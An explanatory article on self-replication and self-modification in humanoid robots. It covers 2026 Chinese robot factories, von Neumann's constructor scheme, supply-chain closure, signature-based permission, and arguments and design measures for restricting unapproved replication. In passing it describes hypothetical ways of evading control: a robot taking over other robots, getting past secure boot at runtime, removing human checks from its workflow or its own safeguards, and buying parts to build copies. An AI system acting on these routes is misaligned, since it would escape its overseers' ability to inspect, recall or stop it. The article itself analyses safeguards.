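# Limits on self-replication and self-modification in humanoid robots

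## What self-replication and self-modification mean for a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot is a roughly human-shaped machine with a head, a trunk, two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. In 2026 several Chinese companies opened production lines to make these robots by the thousand, and in at least one of the factories humanoid robots do part of the work. The companies also want their robots to keep learning after leaving the factory. Two ideas from older theory therefore apply to real products. *Self-replication* means that a robot or a group of robots produces more working robots of its own kind. *Self-modification* means that a robot starts or carries out a lasting change to its own software, learned behaviour, memory or body. The factories of 2026 are far from self-replication, but mild forms of self-modification are already product features.

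### Who does what in a humanoid factory

UBTECH, a robot maker based in Shenzhen, opened a plant in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026. It can produce 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). UBTECH calls it the world's first plant with that capacity. That claim is doubtful, because a line in Foshan with the same annual capacity had started up on 29 March, according to Newsgd's *China's first automated humanoid robot line, with 10,000-unit annual capacity, starts production*. Demand has so far been far below capacity. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026).

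*China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026), relaying UBTECH's announcement, reports that two of the company's models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, unload, stack and carry materials at the Liuzhou factory. Robotic arms, driverless carts, rotating worktables, and manipulators that support heavy parts handle the final assembly. The Cruzr robots therefore have a more modest role than the company's slogan for Liuzhou, that robots build robots, suggests. Software that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules the work orders and distributes the material, and each finished robot is tested for more than four hours. Gasgoo describes the Cruzr robots as working with human operators, though it does not list which assembly steps the staff keep.

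XPENG, an electric car maker, started its own production line for a humanoid called IRON four days earlier. XPENG (2026) stated that machines carry out more than 80 percent of the core processes there and that the first IRON walked off the line by itself. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) contrasts this automated final assembly with the semi-manual work the industry has usually relied on. XPENG uses the same slogan as UBTECH, but the "robots" that build its robots appear to be ordinary production machinery, since the first jobs it has announced for IRON are guided tours, shopping assistance and patrols. The company had aimed for mass production by the end of 2026 and now plans to start in January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026).

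Both plants depend on outside suppliers. About 85 percent of IRON's supply chain overlaps with that of XPENG's cars, according to 杨 (2026) in *具身智能泡沫褪去，车企“造人”要过三道生死关*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Established car suppliers can provide the motors, batteries, control computers and cooling. The other 15 percent has no such supplier base. It consists of the hands, miniature joints, finger and wrist wiring, and flexible skin, which the automated line also cannot handle without a good deal of manual work. Published accounts of the Liuzhou plant begin with materials arriving for unloading and describe no manufacture of chips, magnets or battery cells on the site.

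### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to reproduce. He imagined it in a store of loose parts. Its main component is a *constructor*, which reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from the parts. A constructor given a description of itself builds a second constructor, but the second one has no description to work from, so it cannot build a third. Including the description in itself would not solve this, because it would then have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

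Von Neumann solved this problem by using the description twice. The constructor follows it as a set of instructions, and a copying device then duplicates it symbol by symbol without interpreting it. A *controller* directs both steps, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases the machine. If D stands for the constructor, copier and controller together, and I(D) for the description of D, then the machine D + I(D) makes another D + I(D), which can do the same. Living cells turned out to use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

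Liuzhou has most of the parts of this scheme, but they are scattered. The constructor is the whole workshop, including the people. The description consists of design files, assembly instructions and robot software, which are presumably stored on company computers. The controller is the scheduling system and the managers who release work orders. A Cruzr robot that unloads a pallet is only a small part of the constructor. The question of self-replication therefore applies to groups of robots and the systems that direct them, and rarely to a single robot. Designers can also separate the parts deliberately, as in the *broadcast architecture*, which keeps the description outside the machines and sends them instructions as they work.

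### Closure

Von Neumann assumed that his machine's parts were already available, but real factories have to make or obtain them. *Closure* is the share of a robot's parts, materials, energy and information that a replicating system can supply on its own.

IRON shows how low that share is at present. A robot that only assembled another IRON would supply none of the parts described here. IRON has 76 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements, and 42 of them are in its two hands. Most need an actuator, the unit that drives a joint, which typically combines an electric motor, gears, bearings, a position sensor and drive electronics. Strong small motors use rare-earth magnets. Making these requires mining the ore, separating chemically similar metals, then alloying, pressing, sintering and magnetising the result. Bearings need hardened steel that a specialist has ground to tolerances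 of around a micrometre. IRON's three processors come from a semiconductor industry whose plants each cost billions of dollars, and its solid-state battery cells need their own chemical production line.

XPENG's 80 percent automation figure measures how much of the labour machines perform, not closure. A line could run without human workers and still have no closure in parts if every part were made elsewhere.

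A closure percentage can also mislead. A humanoid line in Beijing stocks more than 1,000 parts for each robot, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Suppose a group of robots learned to make 990 out of 1,000 parts. Its closure by part count would be 99 percent, but it could finish no robots without outside supply, because the missing ten would probably include the processors. The group's ability to replicate depends on which parts are missing and who else can supply them. The same problem extends to tools, since a group that makes its own bearings needs grinding machines and, once those wear out, the means to make more.

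The same holds for energy and information. IRON can plug itself in to charge, but it depends on an external grid for electricity. A robot can carry its working software without carrying the design drawings for its own hand.

### Three routes to more robots

There are cheaper ways to get another robot than building one. People tend to conflate three routes, which differ in speed and in what could stop them.

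*Building a body* is the slow route, and it is limited by the supply of parts. Even with every part in stock, the Liuzhou line needs ten minutes per robot plus several hours of testing, and it depends on months of earlier work by other companies.

*Loading the software onto an existing body* skips all that. If a warehouse holds a compatible body without working software, a robot that can copy its own software onto it can produce another working robot, and the copying may take minutes. The main limits are then the supply of empty bodies and any permission needed to load software onto them. An automated store like UBTECH's, which according to Kanchwala holds 112 humanoids in 65 square metres, could in principle supply such bodies, although its robots have already been tested.

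*Taking over another robot* means replacing the software of a working robot that belongs to someone else, or gaining command of it, so it needs no empty body either. The number of humanoids stays the same, but one more of them now runs the intruding software. This counts as replication in the sense used here if "kind" covers the controlling software as well as the hardware. It should, because a takeover can spread from robot to robot, as a built copy can. Limiting the supply of magnets or motors would not prevent this kind of replication.

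### Four things a robot can change in itself

Self-modification also needs dividing up, because a robot that remembers a face and a robot that rewrites its walking controller both fit the definition.

The *learned policy* is the trained network that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Further training changes it, often in ways that nobody can identify by inspecting the numbers inside it. *Memory and skills* are what the robot stores or adds around that network. Gasgoo reports that IRON can recognise and remember the people it meets and can map a new place after walking through it once. XPENG also plans a store where developers sell packaged skills. The *task workflow* is the order of jobs and the conditions attached to them, such as when to stop and ask a person. Users can already give IRON task lists by voice or app. If the robot itself removed a human check from such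 a list, its behaviour could change a great deal without any retraining. The *body* consists of tools, batteries, sensors and limbs.

XPENG, the manufacturer of IRON, intends to release new abilities for the robot by wireless download. When the company's engineers write, approve and send an update, they are modifying the robot, even though a program on the robot installs the files. An update becomes self-modification when the robot or the fleet supplies the content of the change or starts it.

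### "Unconstrained", and four awkward cases

Replication is *unconstrained* when the robots need no outside permission for each copy or batch, however many they make. Outside permission comes from someone the robots can neither command nor impersonate. A fully automatic plant that makes 10,000 robots under a work order is constrained as long as somebody outside the system had to approve the order. Replication is unconstrained even when a single robot makes one copy without anyone's approval, and if its copies can do the same, their numbers can grow exponentially.

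Each humanoid from Liuzhou has more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, which a dedicated system tightens (张 and 刘, 2026, *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*). UBTECH's chairman, Zhou Jian, has named torque tightening as work that humanoids could take on in future, China Daily reported. A humanoid that tightened every screw in its successor would still have done only one step of assembly. A fair test of self-replication is whether a new robot would still appear without everything the robots do not control, including the staff, the deliveries and the work orders. At Liuzhou it would not, though that could change gradually, one task at a time, without any single task looking decisive.

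UBTECH's Walker S2 can swap its own battery, according to a machine-written brief, DoNews' *柳州优必选万台级人形机器人工厂投产* (2026). Although this alters the robot's body, the swap is maintenance if the new pack is identical, because the robot stays in its approved configuration. Fitting a larger pack, or one of unknown origin, is self-modification even if the hands make the same movements, because the robot then differs from the machine its maker tested.

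A fleet of robots may also retrain overnight on its own data. XPENG expects a continuous cycle in which working robots produce data, the data improve the models, and better models open up new uses. Whether this is self-modification depends on who controls the process. The manufacturer has modified the fleet if engineers choose the data, test the new policy and approve its release. If the pipeline starts by itself and installs whatever it produces, the fleet has modified itself, even though no individual robot did anything unusual. Neither case adds robots, but a mistake spreads further because every robot has the same fault by morning.

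A robot that orders parts online is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Buying parts does not change its closure, because the supply is still external, but low closure is weak protection wherever sellers will deliver to anyone who pays. Ordering a replacement gripper is repair, whereas ordering a full set of actuators and a processor board and hiring a firm to assemble them amounts to replication, with other people's factories as the constructor. A seller's acceptance of an order does not count as outside permission, because the seller agreed only to supply a part and nobody asked whether another robot should be built.

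### Permission that a machine can check

Permission is useful only if a robot, or an empty body, can tell real permission from a forgery. The basic tool for this is the *digital signature*. The signer uses a secret number, called the private key, to compute a short code from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the file, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file, but not that the approval was wise or that the key wasn't stolen.

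*Secure boot* checks software signatures when the robot is switched on. A small program in read-only memory checks the next program's signature before starting it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the software that moves the limbs. If a check fails, the robot refuses to start the program or falls back to an older approved version. Secure boot only checks what the robot loads at start-up, so an attacker can get past it by exploiting a flaw while the robot is running. Changes to learned data can also get past it if the boot process doesn't examine that data.

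All this depends on the *root of trust*, a small tamper-resistant part of the hardware that holds secret keys and that every other security check relies on. It has to be hardware because an intruder who can replace software could also replace a checker written in software. Gasgoo reports that IRON has a dedicated onboard security key to protect information and privacy. This is a related use of protected keys, but it doesn't show whether the robot refuses software that XPENG has not signed.

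*Commissioning* is the step that turns an assembled body into a working robot by giving it an identity, keys and software. UBTECH gives each robot from Liuzhou a unique serial number, which lets the company trace its parts and test results, but anyone can copy a serial number. Commissioning can tie the number to a secret key inside the root of trust, so that the robot can prove its identity by signing a fresh challenge. If the factory's scheduling software can issue these identities on its own, whoever controls that software can commission robots without outside permission.

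## Why a robot system might be denied unlimited replication

A factory system that can commission robots without outside permission can also use them to build the next batch. How much this matters depends first on how the number of robots grows, because machines that help build their successors increase differently from the products of an ordinary plant.

### Straight lines and doublings

A plant with fixed output adds the same number of robots every year. Starting from 1,000 robots, a plant that makes 10,000 a year, the capacity of the Liuzhou factory, brings the total to 51,000 after five years. If the robots themselves build robots, each new one adds to the capacity for building more, and the total follows the formula

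N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the starting number, t is the time that has passed and T is the doubling time. With 1,000 robots and a doubling time of six months, five years contain ten doublings, so the total is 1,000 × 2^10, or 1,024,000.

After two years the plant is still ahead, with 21,000 robots to the replicating group's 16,000, and half of the group's million robots appear in the last six months. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time, T. If T is one year, the replicating group has only 32,000 robots after five years, fewer than the plant, and needs almost another year to catch up.

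The formula holds only while every robot contributes to production, none wears out, and parts, energy and factory space keep pace. Real production runs into limits. Elon Musk, head of the car maker Tesla, said in January 2026 that production of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, would follow an S-curve, with a very slow start. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that output rises more slowly the more new parts and steps a product has.

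Exponential growth doesn't require self-replication. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies worldwide made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. The companies achieved this growth with human staff, from a tiny base, and mostly for buyers who wanted robots for research or marketing. But investors and managers had to approve each expansion and could have refused. Unconstrained replication removes those decisions, which is a better reason for concern than exponential growth itself.

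### Why people want robots that replicate

On 3 February 2026, Musk replied to a post on X that asked whether SpaceX's plans to launch computing power into space were how von Neumann probes would start. These are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find in other planetary systems. *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Optimus Can Build Civilization On Any Planet* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that Musk agreed and added that Optimus would be the first such machine and could set up a civilisation unaided on any suitable planet. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (The News International, 2026) reports that in June he wrote that a "legion" of Optimus robots combined with solar panels would make up the first such probe. The June version is more plausible because it includes a group of robots and a source of energy, but it still leaves out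 the mines, refineries and chip plants needed to build copies.

Binder (2026) makes a more careful economic case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, which estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all human cognitive work and control robots. He starts from US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what machines and buildings each industry holds. In today's economy, extra factories would stand idle for lack of workers, but if industry could also manufacture its workers, it could reinvest its output in more capacity. Using von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand, Binder estimates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive would hardly change this, because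 they are a small part of the total.

Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, which he considers conservative on the whole. His main assumption is the AI required, and he writes that current systems are not close to it. The yearly doubling also applies only once the economy is automated. Growth would be slower during the transition, and he expects total production to take several years to double for the first time and electricity generation to take about four.

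Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published its own analysis of the "industrial explosion" in 2025. The group also estimated about one year per doubling for fully automated robot factories using existing physical technology, and days or weeks for much later machines that build at the scale of molecules. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous replicators take over, and finally factories place individual atoms. They discuss a case for weekly doubling, which would turn 1,000 robots into more than a million in ten weeks. Nobody has built the technology for that, so the yearly figure is more useful for humanoids.

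The benefits of replication could be very large. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that an automated economy could reach that level within a decade or so. Private owners have an incentive too, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched the safety research organisation Convergent Robotics in 2026, expect intelligent robots to make houses, medicines and food much cheaper, but still regard replication as a danger. Delaying these benefits is a real drawback of any restriction.

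The case for replication is strongest in space, because Mars has no suppliers and any robot that the group cannot build there has to come by rocket. The case for replication without permission is weaker, because a radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, and robots that need months to build a batch could easily wait for an answer. Asking for permission would become impractical only at interstellar distances. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a probe there would wait over eight years for each reply.

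### The supply-chain objection

Robots can't make their own parts, which is the most obvious reply to worries about runaway replication. Optimus has roughly 10,000 unique parts, and Tesla needs processors from partners including Samsung and TSMC, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*. Tesla has installed most of a line meant to produce a million robots a year, but reaching 20,000 a week will take at least another year. Musk explains that some 10,000 things have to go right and that the slowest sets the pace of production, according to *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* found that output rose about tenfold within months in 2026, but the hands and the automated equipment kept causing trouble. In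 December, chips and parts were still too scarce for wide-scale production, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. Since one of the world's richest companies has this much difficulty, robots working alone won't do better any time soon.

According to Denain and Rivière, the first part to run short would be the precision *reducer*, a gear unit that trades a motor's speed for the turning force a joint needs. Even if every reducer of the scarcest types went into humanoids, current output would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. In the worked example, the robots would hit that ceiling at the start of the fifth year. New factories are another limit, since they take six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. A six-month doubling time would therefore require faster construction than almost anyone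 manages now. The estimates exclude the effect of robots building robots, which would come later and shorten these times.

The objection therefore holds for the next few years, but a cautious regulator might not base a permanent policy on it. Binder's calculation avoids the objection by counting the whole economy, which already makes most of its own parts. A fleet of humanoids is far from being able to do this, but a country with automated mines, foundries and chip plants would be much closer. A shortage of reducers also would not stop software from spreading across existing robots.

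Amira Abdel-Rahman, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds inchworm-like robots that connect premade magnetic parts into new robots. A program calculates how many robots a job needs and assigns each one to build the structure, a copy of itself or a bigger robot. No person controls the copying, and only the supply of parts limits it. According to Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, does not consider runaway replication a problem while people make the parts, but he sees many questions to settle if that changes.

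### Inspection and recall

Five arguments support denying robots unlimited replication, and they rest on different premises, so someone can reject one and keep the others. The most direct is that robots could multiply faster than inspectors can examine them. If inspectors can examine 50,000 new robots a year, they keep up for the first three years of the worked example. In the fourth year the robots build 192,000 more, and the inspectors reach about a quarter of them. In the fifth year the robots build 768,000, and the inspectors reach one in fifteen.

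Recall gets harder in the same way. If a year passes between the first faulty robot and the order to withdraw the model, the fleet will have quadrupled. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how fast anyone can intervene. A permanent network connection to every robot would be quicker, but it creates security and privacy problems.

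This argument assumes that inspection grows more slowly than the fleet, which might not be true if robots did the inspecting. Robot inspection would probably work for loose screws and worn bearings. It is much less convincing for software flaws, because an inspector running the same software may have the same blind spot. A fast-growing human-run factory can also outpace its inspectors, but its managers can stop the line until the inspectors catch up.

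### Faults that pass to the copy

Any factory can repeat a design error in thousands of products, but when robots build copies of themselves, an error can also change how many copies are made. If one robot in the example skips a long safety test and therefore doubles every five months instead of six, its line will number 4,096 robots after five years, compared with 1,024 for a robot that kept the test. This can happen without anyone designing the faster line or any robot wanting to spread.

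For this to happen, copies must inherit the change. Software can be safer than biology here, because a computer can check a copied file digit by digit and reject it if anything differs. A fleet that copied only one approved file would give such a process very little variation to work on, but robots that change their own policies or workflows supply that variation. Replication and self-modification are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone, and strictly limiting one reduces the risk from the other.

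A harmful goal could spread the same way as a skipped test. Lipson suggests giving robots many examples of ethical behaviour to learn from. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, replies that nobody can prepare guidelines for every situation, though he doesn't expect self-replicating robots to take over any time soon. Alt and colleagues are also concerned that a robot with access to its own hardware might remove its safeguards, and might build and maintain other robots.

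A uniform fleet is easier to repair as long as the robots accept updates, since a single update can fix every copy. This advantage disappears if the fault they share is that they no longer accept updates.

### Robots that nobody ordered

If a humanoid breaks someone's arm today, the victim can at least look for a buyer, a manufacturer and a software developer. According to *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), courts have not yet tested how product liability, warranty and consumer protection law divide the blame among those three. A robot that other robots built on their own initiative may have no buyer, and its manufacturers are machines that can't pay damages.

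This argument assumes that someone can be responsible for a robot only if a person chose to bring it into existence. But a statute could make a robot's owner liable for its copies regardless, much as the owner of a cow generally owns its calf whether or not the owner planned the birth. An insurer might reasonably find this the least persuasive argument for an outright prohibition, because liability insurance could cover much of the gap. However, the rule would require someone to trace each copy back to its origin, and after ten doublings the original owner could be liable for a thousand robots and unable to compensate anyone. The argument is a better reason to require a record of every robot than to limit their number.

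### Materials, energy and grey goo

Robots also compete with people for materials, energy and space. The amounts are modest at first. A million robots drawing an average of 500 watts each would need 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Ten more doublings would produce about a billion robots, which would use roughly as much electricity as the United States does now.

Binder doubts that minerals would stop such growth, since mining accounts for only about one percent of output and even large increases in its cost would slow the economy little. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy could switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, with doubling times closer to two years. This makes the conflict with human needs more serious, because scarcity wouldn't end it early. He expects the competition to begin with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery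 and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods for a time. The argument from resources therefore assumes that growth gets priority over what people want to use. A government could prevent that without banning replication, by taxing robots or reserving land and electricity.

*Grey goo* is the historical and most extreme form of this worry. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described it as a worst case for nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines would turn living matter into copies of themselves and destroy the biosphere within days. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, prefer the term "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's living environment.

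Drexler (2004) later called the scenario of runaway replicators an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He wrote that physical law does not forbid them, but that nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering, because desktop factories that don't replicate would make the same products more simply. He thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology under economic and strategic competition.

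The grey-goo scenario does not fit humanoids well. A grey-goo machine finds everything it needs in its surroundings, whereas a robot with thousands of bought parts cannot turn a forest into processors and magnets. Drexler's point about incentives applies better, since a specialised production line will usually assemble robots more cheaply than humanoids can. But the places where Musk wants to send Optimus have no supplier to buy from, so a machine that can use local material is worth the extra engineering there.

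### Power without consent

Rulers have always needed taxpayers to fund them and soldiers to obey them, and company owners have needed staff, who could walk out. Binder argues that full automation would weaken this dependence, and compares the result to states whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Alt and colleagues apply the argument to coups. In a sufficiently automated military, the number of people who must agree to a coup could fall from thousands to a few at the top.

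On a call with Tesla investors in October 2025, Musk said he was worried about building an "enormous robot army" and then being ousted, and asked whether he would have "at least a strong influence" over it, according to Electrek (2025). He was defending a pay package that would give him more votes. He wanted influence, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025). Tesla's shareholders would then still be able to check him, but the people who live among the robots would have no vote unless they owned shares.

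One concern about unlimited replication rests on the premise that robots would obey whoever commands them, even in work that people can now refuse to do. A fleet built in ordinary factories could give its commander the same power, but with self-replication the commander would no longer depend on workers and suppliers to keep building the fleet. A rule requiring permission to replicate helps only if the commander can't also grant that permission.

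### When other countries do not hold back

Binder thinks that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but probably not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have the larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed on a ban, they would still have to stop every other country from building the robots. Growth also compounds, so if production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in such a race, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

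This is a strong objection to a complete ban in one country. It is weaker against a requirement for permission, because the growth lost depends on how long approval takes. If approval adds a week to each six-month doubling, the 1,000 robots become about 790,000 after five years instead of 1,024,000. If it adds a month, they become only about 380,000. Approvals issued while the previous batch is still under construction would cause no delay. Competition would still push governments towards quick approvals with little scrutiny, and a rival that skipped approvals would save some money.

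A country also has selfish reasons to limit robot replication, whatever its neighbours do. Robots that its inspectors missed would be in its own hospitals and on its own streets, and its citizens would lose influence over whoever commanded the robots. But restraint would not protect the country from a neighbour with a much larger robot industry. For that reason, unilateral rules can address domestic accidents better than military competition, and scientists who propose red lines for AI have sought international agreement.

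### Who decides, and how many

People could also approve exponential growth themselves. A government that wanted a million robots in five years could approve each of the ten doublings, and the replication would still be constrained in the sense used here. A permission rule determines who decides how many robots there should be, but it doesn't set the number.

Requiring a signed order for each robot answers some of the arguments for denial. Someone has asked for every robot, and inspectors have a chance to object to a known fault. But approval doesn't reduce the electricity that a million robots use, and it may not make them any easier to recall. To address concerns about numbers, the rule would also need a cap on how many robots can be built, or a requirement that inspection capacity grow before the next batch. If a fleet's owner approves its growth, the rule does nothing to limit the owner's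 power, but a public authority with the same right could build up a fleet of its own.

Requiring permission for each batch is still worthwhile because it keeps the other choices open. A government that decides 64,000 robots are too many can refuse the next batch, provided the robots cannot build it without permission.

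## Design limits on building new robot bodies

Designers can make it harder to build an unapproved batch of robots by how they choose parts, lay out production and turn a new body into a working robot. Most of the ideas for doing this come from people who worried about microscopic machines long before anyone mass-produced humanoids.

The Foresight Institute, an American nanotechnology think tank, drew up guidelines for self-replicating machines after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The guidelines advise designers to make any replicator depend on outside instructions or on artificial "vitamins", ingredients that it cannot make and that do not occur in nature. They also recommend termination dates, audit trails, and control wiring that prevents subassemblies from working alone. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, went further in *Kinematic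 Self-Replicating Machines*, calling for national and international law to prohibit every replicator that is not "inherently safe", meaning that it is unable to evolve by design and does not compete with living things for resources. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that required, among other things, a study of self-replicating nanoscale machines, but the final law required only a study of molecular self-assembly.

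Nobody has built the machines that the guidelines were meant for, so there is little evidence of how well they work. The guidelines also assume that a replicator is loose in nature, whereas a humanoid would be loose in an industrial economy, where almost every vitamin (a part or material it cannot make itself) is for sale.

### Controlled parts

A *controlled part* is a component that every robot needs but the robots cannot make, and whose supply someone records. Designers include one to keep closure incomplete. The best evidence that this gap can last comes from engineers who wanted full closure.

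In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory for the Moon that would copy itself. A 100-ton "seed" would mine lunar soil, extract the chemical elements, make parts and assemble another 100 tons of machinery each year. The team's report, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), divides closure into three questions: whether the factory can make every kind of part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. Wherever the answer is no, the designers add a machine, whose own parts may require still more machines. This process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part to produce it.

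The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own structure. A factory that used only 18 chemical elements would need 45 kilograms for complete closure, and one that used the 84 elements in their estimate for American industry would need 2,984. But every version passed 90 percent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. The last few percent therefore required ten to a thousand times as much raw material as everything before them, and the team concluded that it might be cheaper to import 5 to 10 percent of the factory from Earth. Their candidates for import included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

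A safety designer can use the same result to limit replication, because the parts that a lunar engineer would import first are the ones that robots would find hardest to make. Microchips are the hardest of all. Friedman, a replicator theorist quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, points out that producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

Relying on a controlled part is most burdensome in space. By Friedman's formula, each ton of imports supports 1/(1 − C) tons of machinery in a system with closure C, which is 10 tons at 90 percent closure and 25 tons at 96 percent. A lunar industry that grew to a million tons at 96 percent closure would still need 40,000 tons from Earth. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) argues against stopping just short of full closure because the imports grow exponentially along with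 the industry. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), adding material from asteroids to lunar material would permit full physical closure. People would therefore have to keep choosing to require a controlled part while the economic reasons against it grew.

On Earth the main drawback is dependence on the supplier of the controlled part. A fire or strike at the supplier would stop legitimate production too, and the supplier's home country gains leverage over everyone else's robots.

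Choosing which part to track is difficult because a humanoid has more than 40 joints, according to The News International's *Study reveals Germany's edge in humanoid robot parts* (2026), and each joint contains several candidates. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of the supply at 90 percent for the permanent magnets in the motors but only 40 percent for precision bearings, with Japan at 25 percent and Germany at 20. Despite this concentration, a record of every magnet would be almost useless, because magnets are small, interchangeable and widely used in cars, power tools and loudspeakers. Gearboxes are more promising. They are big enough to engrave with a serial number, and they come from a short list of companies that includes Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*.

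The other good candidate is the chip that contains the root of trust. It is cheap, robots could not make it, and it already holds a secret key that distinguishes it from every other chip. However, the joints would turn without it. Only the approved software requires the chip, so a builder using different software could leave it out. Software cannot replace a gearbox, but any gearbox of the right size will work, so a careful designer would control both the chip and the gearboxes.

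### Instructions from outside

In the *broadcast architecture*, a central computer sends instructions to many constructors, which carry out each step without storing the whole plan. The NASA team had already noted that a lunar factory could copy itself while people on Earth supplied the information. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. If something blocks the messages, the ribosomes make nothing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists three advantages: the constructors are simpler, the operator can quickly switch them to a new product, and a constructor that escapes cannot work alone.

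The rule allows fast growth. One design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* has tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms, doubling their number until the surfaces are full. The parts, power and control signals come from outside, and the arms stop if any of these is cut off. An owner would keep most of the economic benefit of replication and could still switch it off.

Only some of this carries over to humanoids. A microscopic constructor can do without a memory, but a humanoid needs cameras and a large memory for its ordinary work. If a robot has assembled ten thousand shoulders and then trained on its own recordings, its learned policy contains the instructions for a shoulder, even if nobody sent it the full plan. Freitas and Merkle advise keeping instructions concrete. This matters for humanoids because a command like "turn this screw to 1.2 newton metres" teaches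 a robot very little, whereas "assemble a shoulder" is useful only to a robot that already knows how. Buyers want robots that need less detailed instructions, so commercial development is moving away from the safer kind.

A more realistic limit is probably to withhold information that a robot cannot learn by observing its own work, such as the software inside the motor drives, the calibration data for each joint, and the plans for stations where it doesn't work. A plant could also use torque tools and test benches that operate only when they receive a signed instruction for the next step. UBTECH's scheduling software already sends work orders to the machines at Liuzhou, but issuing orders for efficiency doesn't necessarily keep the plans from the robots.

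This approach makes production depend on a network connection. It also makes the central computer the most valuable target in the factory, because an intruder who takes it over gains the plans and control of every constructor, rather than just one.

### Splitting production between sites

If no site can make a whole robot, a captured factory or a faulty scheduling system cannot make one either. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, was at the opposite extreme. Ford brought in iron ore, coal and rubber from its own mines, coalfields and plantations, and turned them into finished cars at the complex. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making and assembling parts.

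Writers on nanotechnology proposed dividing the work at a much smaller scale. Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) describes factories made of specialised machines, any of which would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket" if removed. It draws on *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), in which Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing capacity can grow quickly without any general-purpose machine that copies itself. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler also compared such systems in 2004 to a blacksmith's tools. A blacksmith can use one set of tools to make a second, but the tools do nothing by themselves.

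This comparison does not hold for humanoids, because a general-purpose robot is more like the blacksmith than the hammer. Its makers are trying to give it the skill and muscle that Drexler wanted to keep outside the system. The argument for specialised machines is therefore partly an argument against using humanoids to build humanoids at all. A plant could keep its robot arms and conveyors, which cannot walk away and work elsewhere, and give humanoids only the jobs that would not help them build a body.

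Splitting production across sites also fails as a safeguard if the same people or software control them all, because the sites still act as a single replicator. It works only if the sites have different owners who can each refuse an order. The split adds freight and duplicate testing, and it slows design changes.

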